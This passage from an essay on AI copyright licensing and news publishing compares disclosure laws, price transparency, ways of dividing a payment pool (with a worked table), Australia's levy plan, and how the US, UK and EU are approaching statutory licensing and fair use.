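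Some disclosure duties already exist. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training data that lists the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, by amount of content. Since January 2026, California has required developers to describe their training data in general terms. A newspaper might learn from the European summary that a developer had crawled its site, but not which stories the developer used or how much they contributed.

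The TRAIN Act, a bill that Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would help more. A copyright owner with good reason to think a developer had trained on its work could obtain a subpoena for the training records. If the developer did not comply, a court could presume that it had copied the work. The owner would still have to win the argument about fair use.

Publishing the prices of individual deals could backfire. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that companies charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, probably because the few producers could see one another's discounts and stopped offering them. In AI licensing, the buyers are few and large, so they might use published prices to coordinate on low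 offers. Delayed averages for groups of similar publishers would give a newspaper a benchmark with less of this risk.

### Attribution, inclusion and the division of one pool

Radsch and Montoya want the law to require systems that detect which sources an AI answer relies on and distribute money accordingly. Radsch compares this to Content ID, YouTube's tool for finding copyrighted material in videos, and says that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forced companies to create such tools. But the Act required platforms to remove infringing material when owners complained, not to search for it automatically. YouTube introduced Content ID in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it, so the threat of liability probably mattered more than a technical mandate. The tasks also differ, because Content ID looks for copies, while an AI answer usually rewrites its sources.

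Even perfect attribution would not make the division of licensing money fair to local news. Suppose a collecting body has $1 million to divide among four publishers, one of which is a website that rewrites other outlets' stories. It could give each publisher $20,000 first and divide the remaining $920,000 by usage.

| Publisher | Answers using its work | Journalists | By usage | By newsroom size | Minimum, then usage |
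|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 600,000 | 150 | $600,000 | $750,000 | $572,000 |
| Rewriting site | 300,000 | 5 | $300,000 | $25,000 | $296,000 |
| Regional broadcaster | 99,000 | 40 | $99,000 | $200,000 | $111,080 |
| Small-town newspaper | 1,000 | 5 | $1,000 | $25,000 | $20,920 |

The rewriting site does best when the body pays by usage. The other three, including the national and the small-town newspaper, do best when it pays by newsroom size. The minimum payment greatly helps the small-town newspaper and costs the national one less than 5 percent of its income from the pool.

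Usage-based payment rewards volume, which AI makes easy to produce. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using AI to create hundreds of thousands of songs and using bots to stream them. They said he had collected more than $10 million in royalties. A website could similarly publish rewritten articles and collect payments by using automated questions to prompt AI systems to draw on them. Music services have also begun to exclude less popular recordings from payment. Since 2024, Spotify has paid nothing for recordings with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year.

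Payment by newsroom size rewards hiring reporters, which is closer to what Radsch wants. The Australian government plans to divide any levy money this way. Its consultation paper gives the example of A$100 million shared among 2,000 journalists, or A$50,000 each, so an organisation with 15 journalists would receive A$750,000. Recipients would have to keep at least the number of journalists that determined their payment. But the formula doesn't account for whether anyone uses the journalists' work, and a government agency has to decide who counts as a journalist, which gives it some influence over the press however carefully it writes the definition.

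The Australian Government's *NBI legislation finalised* announced that regional journalists, small and medium-sized publishers, and media serving under-represented communities would count for 20 percent more than others. If a quarter of the 2,000 journalists qualified, each of them would bring in about A$57,000 and each of the others about A$48,000. The supplement is useful, but only registered outlets can receive it. To register, an outlet needs more than A$150,000 in annual revenue, and Fisher and Park report that 35 percent of the members of one association of local and independent publishers earn less than that. A separate grants programme for the smallest outlets will receive 5 percent of the levy money.

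In *The Same Regulator That Counts 2,864 Australian News Outlets Would Fund Fewer*, a statement by his company Man of Many, Purcell (2026) argues that fewer than 100 outlets would benefit. He has an interest in a different formula and wrote before the government raised the required number of deals to eight. The figures may also be hard to compare, because one company can own dozens of outlets.

Minimum payments help such outlets most directly, but they reward publishers for splitting up. If the rewriting site in the table registered as ten separate sites, it would collect $422,000 instead of $296,000. The small-town newspaper would lose only $180, and the national newspaper would lose $108,000. Minimum payments are also expensive when there are many recipients. Paying each of the ILC's 3,000 members $20,000 would cost $60 million a year.

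Radsch compares her inclusion rules to must-carry laws, which require distributors to carry certain content. The American version may not be the one she wants, because a local television station that demands carriage from a cable company gets no fee. A station that wants a fee has to negotiate for it and risk being dropped, so popular stations get paid while weaker ones settle for unpaid carriage. Under a similar AI rule, a small-town newspaper would appear in ChatGPT's answers but would receive no payment.

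### Open access and fair use

Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who want to preserve fair use, say the open web is closing in two ways. AI companies lock up data through exclusive contracts, and publishers protect themselves with blocks, lawsuits and licence demands. Macpherson and Tumadóttir warn that a new bargain between these two groups might suit both while shutting out researchers, libraries, archives and small developers, a danger that Radsch and Montoya say less about.

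Payment rules could narrow fair use if courts treated every licence on sale as evidence that copying without one harms the market. For example, a university researcher who wants to analyse how 500 local newspapers covered school closures might be able to rely on fair use today, but not if publishers could point to a $10,000 licence for the same purpose. Congress could avoid much of this problem by requiring payment only from large commercial AI services and stating that the licence's existence has no bearing on fair use by anybody else.

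A well-designed statutory licence might keep more of the web open. If AI companies had to pay whether or not a newspaper blocked them, the newspaper would have less reason to block crawlers, including those run by archives. Publishers that negotiate separately have more reason to block crawlers, because they have to withhold their work to get a price for it.

### Where legislators and governments stand

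The House of Lords committee and the European Parliament study that Radsch cites recommend different remedies. The committee wants the British government to rule out any new copyright exception for AI training, and to strengthen licensing, transparency and enforcement. Rights holders could still refuse to license their work. The study recommends statutory licensing with royalties set by a regulator, which would remove that right. Peukert wrote both the study and the ProMarket article, so they count as one opinion in favour of regulated access. Radsch's version of statutory licensing, which includes an opt-out, lies between the two. Without a statutory scheme, she wants AI companies to obtain explicit consent before collecting training data.

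Neither document binds a government. British ministers originally favoured letting AI companies train on any work unless its owner opted out. A commentary on longform.social says the government's 2026 report moves towards licensing but gives no timeline or means of getting there. It adds that the European Parliament has adopted a report by the German member Axel Voss, which treats collective management organisations as central to a workable system. The Parliament cannot propose EU legislation on its own, so any new law would have to start with the European Commission.

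The US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that some AI training would not qualify as fair use. But it recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now, and considering extended collective licensing if the market failed for particular kinds of work. The Office and Radsch disagree mainly about timing, since the Office wanted evidence of market failure before government intervention.

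Radsch finds support for local news in both parties in Congress, naming the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Ron Wyden and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, but supporters have not agreed on a remedy. In July 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without express consent. The bill would strengthen the right to refuse such use, whereas a statutory licence would replace that right with a right to payment. President Trump has dismissed the idea of paying for every copyrighted work an AI system uses.
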